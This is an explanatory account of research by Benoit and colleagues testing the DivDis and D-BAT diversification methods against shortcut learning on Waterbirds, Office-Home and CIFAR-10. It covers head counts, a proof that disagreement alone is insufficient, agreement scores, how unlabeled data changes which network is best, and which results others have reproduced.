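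On Office-Home, much of this variation has little to do with disagreement, because ERM varies by a similar amount. D-BAT improves on ERM with eight of the ten networks, usually by 3 points or less, and DivDis does worse than ERM with seven. On Waterbirds-CC, by contrast, the ViT-B/16 pretrained on labeled images scores slightly higher than the corresponding ResNet-50 with ERM but 48 points lower with DivDis. A network that does well with ERM may therefore be a bad choice for DivDis.

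### Adding more heads

Benoit and colleagues tested whether adding heads, each another chance to find the intended feature, could make up for a poorly chosen network. They used the second-best network for each method and dataset. On Waterbirds-CC, the best DivDis head scored 49.4% with two heads, 51.7% with three, 49.6% with four and 48.4% with five. D-BAT's second model scored about 57%, and the next three scored around 45%, so an oracle would always have kept the second.

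On Office-Home, DivDis fell from 55.9% with two heads to 53.1% with five, and the best D-BAT model improved by less than a point. With the usual ResNet-50 on Waterbirds-CC, DivDis got worse as the number of heads rose toward 64.

Benoit and colleagues suspect that training fails to minimize the disagreement penalty with more than about eight heads because the penalty is averaged over all pairs. Their formula sums the source loss over the heads, so with $K$ heads the penalty's weight on each head is proportional to $1/K$. With 64 heads, that weight is 1/32 of what it is with two. Raising the overall weight might help, and they suggest penalizing the most similar pair instead of the average.

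These tests don't show that two heads are always enough. Waterbirds-CC has one deliberately added shortcut, but the collages had four features, and DivDis did better on them with four heads than with two.

### Why disagreement alone is not enough

Benoit and colleagues also prove that a large ensemble can satisfy a disagreement requirement and still be useless. Their Proposition 2 concerns $N$ target inputs and two classes. It states that there are $K=2N-1$ classifiers for which

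$$\text{agreement}(h_i,h_j)\le\tfrac12\ \text{ for every pair,}\qquad \max_i\,\text{accuracy}(h_i)\le\tfrac12.$$

Every pair disagrees on at least half the inputs, but no classifier does better than guessing. A small example shows how this can happen:

| Target image | Correct answer | Background head | Useless head |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbird on water | Waterbird | Waterbird | Waterbird |
| Landbird on land | Landbird | Landbird | Waterbird |
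| Waterbird on land | Waterbird | Landbird | Landbird |
| Landbird on water | Landbird | Waterbird | Landbird |

The useless head gets half the images right. It agrees with the background head on half the images, as a perfect bird head would. In both cases the two heads' answers are independent, so the DivDis penalty is zero and can't be used to tell the useless head from the perfect one.

The proof extends this pattern using a Hadamard code, a set of $2N$ strings of $N$ zeros and ones in which any two strings differ in at least half their positions. Such codes exist for some values of $N$, including every power of two. Each string represents one classifier's answers to the $N$ inputs. Flipping the right positions in every string turns one of them into the correct answers without changing where any two strings differ. The other $2N-1$ strings then each differ from the correct answers in at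 least half their positions, which gives seven useless classifiers for the four images above.

The proposition assumes that a network can fit the source data and still give any combination of answers on the target data. Real networks favor some combinations over others, which strongly affects what the heads learn. The useless head classifies a landbird on land as a waterbird, although the training set is full of landbirds on land. A network that generalizes normally would get both matched images right. It could then be independent of the background head only by getting both mismatched images right as well. The proposition therefore shows that the penalty can't succeed without help from the network's own tendencies, not that DivDis will fail.

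Benoit and colleagues used an *agreement score* to see what those tendencies favor. They labeled images with a trained head's answers, trained two new networks on those labels from different random starts, and measured how often the two agreed on new images. A high score means this kind of network readily learns the head's rule.

On a two-class version of CIFAR-10 with a complete spurious correlation, random labels had an agreement score of 0.63 and the correct labels 0.83. D-BAT and DivDis heads scored 0.82 and 0.81 but classified only 60.1% and 57.3% of the test images correctly, so they had learned consistent rules other than the intended one. On Waterbirds, ImageNet pretraining hardly changed the agreement scores, but it raised worst-group accuracy from 25.3% to 59.1% for D-BAT and from 28.9% to 81.3% for DivDis. Pretraining seems to have made bird features one of the things the models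 naturally learn.

### Changing the unlabeled data reverses the best network

If what a network learns most easily matters this much, the best network may depend on the unlabeled data. Benoit and colleagues designed a D-BAT experiment to show this. The task was to separate five CIFAR-10 categories from the other five. They used two artificial shortcuts, one easy for a ResNet-18 to learn and the other easy for a multilayer perceptron (MLP), a simpler network. Both shortcuts always matched the correct label in the roughly 12,000 training images.

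They then made two sets of unlabeled images. In each set, one shortcut was always wrong and the other was wrong half the time. The scores are average accuracies, and chance is 50%.

| Unlabeled data | MLP | ResNet-18 |
|---|---|---|
| The MLP's shortcut is always wrong | 89.2 ± 0.8% | 56.7 ± 0.8% |
| The ResNet's shortcut is always wrong | 55.4 ± 0.3% | 77.0 ± 0.7% |

The better network changes across the four cases, even though the labeled training data are the same. This happens because D-BAT works best at a mix rate of 100%. The first model learns a different shortcut depending on the network, and the second model does well only when that shortcut is always wrong on the unlabeled data. A similar experiment with a vision transformer and a ResNet-18 also reversed which network did better, though less dramatically. Benoit and colleagues didn't try DivDis, whose loss makes such an experiment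 harder to design.

The high scores are weaker evidence that D-BAT learned the intended feature, because the test images came from the same distribution as the unlabeled ones and so changed with them. A second model could score 100% through the new shortcut described earlier, by distinguishing these images from the training images and predicting differently from the first model on all of them.

### Which results another group has reproduced

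The table compares the main original scores with other researchers' results. The Office-Home row shows D-BAT's gain over ERM, and the original range in that row covers two choices of unlabeled data.

| Result | Original | Outside re-run | Outside runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| DivDis, standard Waterbirds, worst group | 81.0–85.6% | 67.7 ± 8.1% (Daniels and colleagues) | Probably 3 |
| DivDis, standard Waterbirds, worst group | 81.0–85.6% | 87.2%, best of four members (Rubinstein and colleagues) | – |
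| DivDis, Waterbirds-CC, worst group | 82.4 ± 1.9% | 70.5 ± 4.7% (Benoit and colleagues) | 3 |
| D-BAT, standard Waterbirds, average | 88.7 ± 0.2% | 60.2 ± 19.4% (Daniels and colleagues) | Probably 3 |
| D-BAT, Office-Home, gain over ERM | 0.0 to 0.7 points | −0.1 points (Benoit and colleagues) | 3 |

Other researchers reproduced DivDis's large gain over ordinary training on Waterbirds-CC, but not its exact score. They have not yet fairly tested D-BAT's small average gain on standard Waterbirds. The best-supported finding is that each method has its own best mix rate, which both Benoit and colleagues and Daniels and colleagues observed.

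Group-robust methods have been more predictable on standard Waterbirds. When Liu, Liu and colleagues re-ran CVaR DRO, LfF, JTT, Group DRO and DFR for their SupER paper, all five had worst-group scores within about 4 points of the published ones. These methods have their own sensitivities, but DivDis and D-BAT are likely to vary more from one setup to another.

Many other headline results each come from a single paper. These include DivDis's scores on MultiNLI-CC, chest X-rays and Lee and colleagues' four CelebA-CC tasks. The later "CelebA-CC" experiments use a different task, so they don't replicate those four results. Re-running the four tasks would be especially useful because the original results table also contains misplaced JTT scores. D-BAT's 90% on colored digits comes only from Pagliardini and colleagues, and all the ACE scores come from the team that developed ACE.
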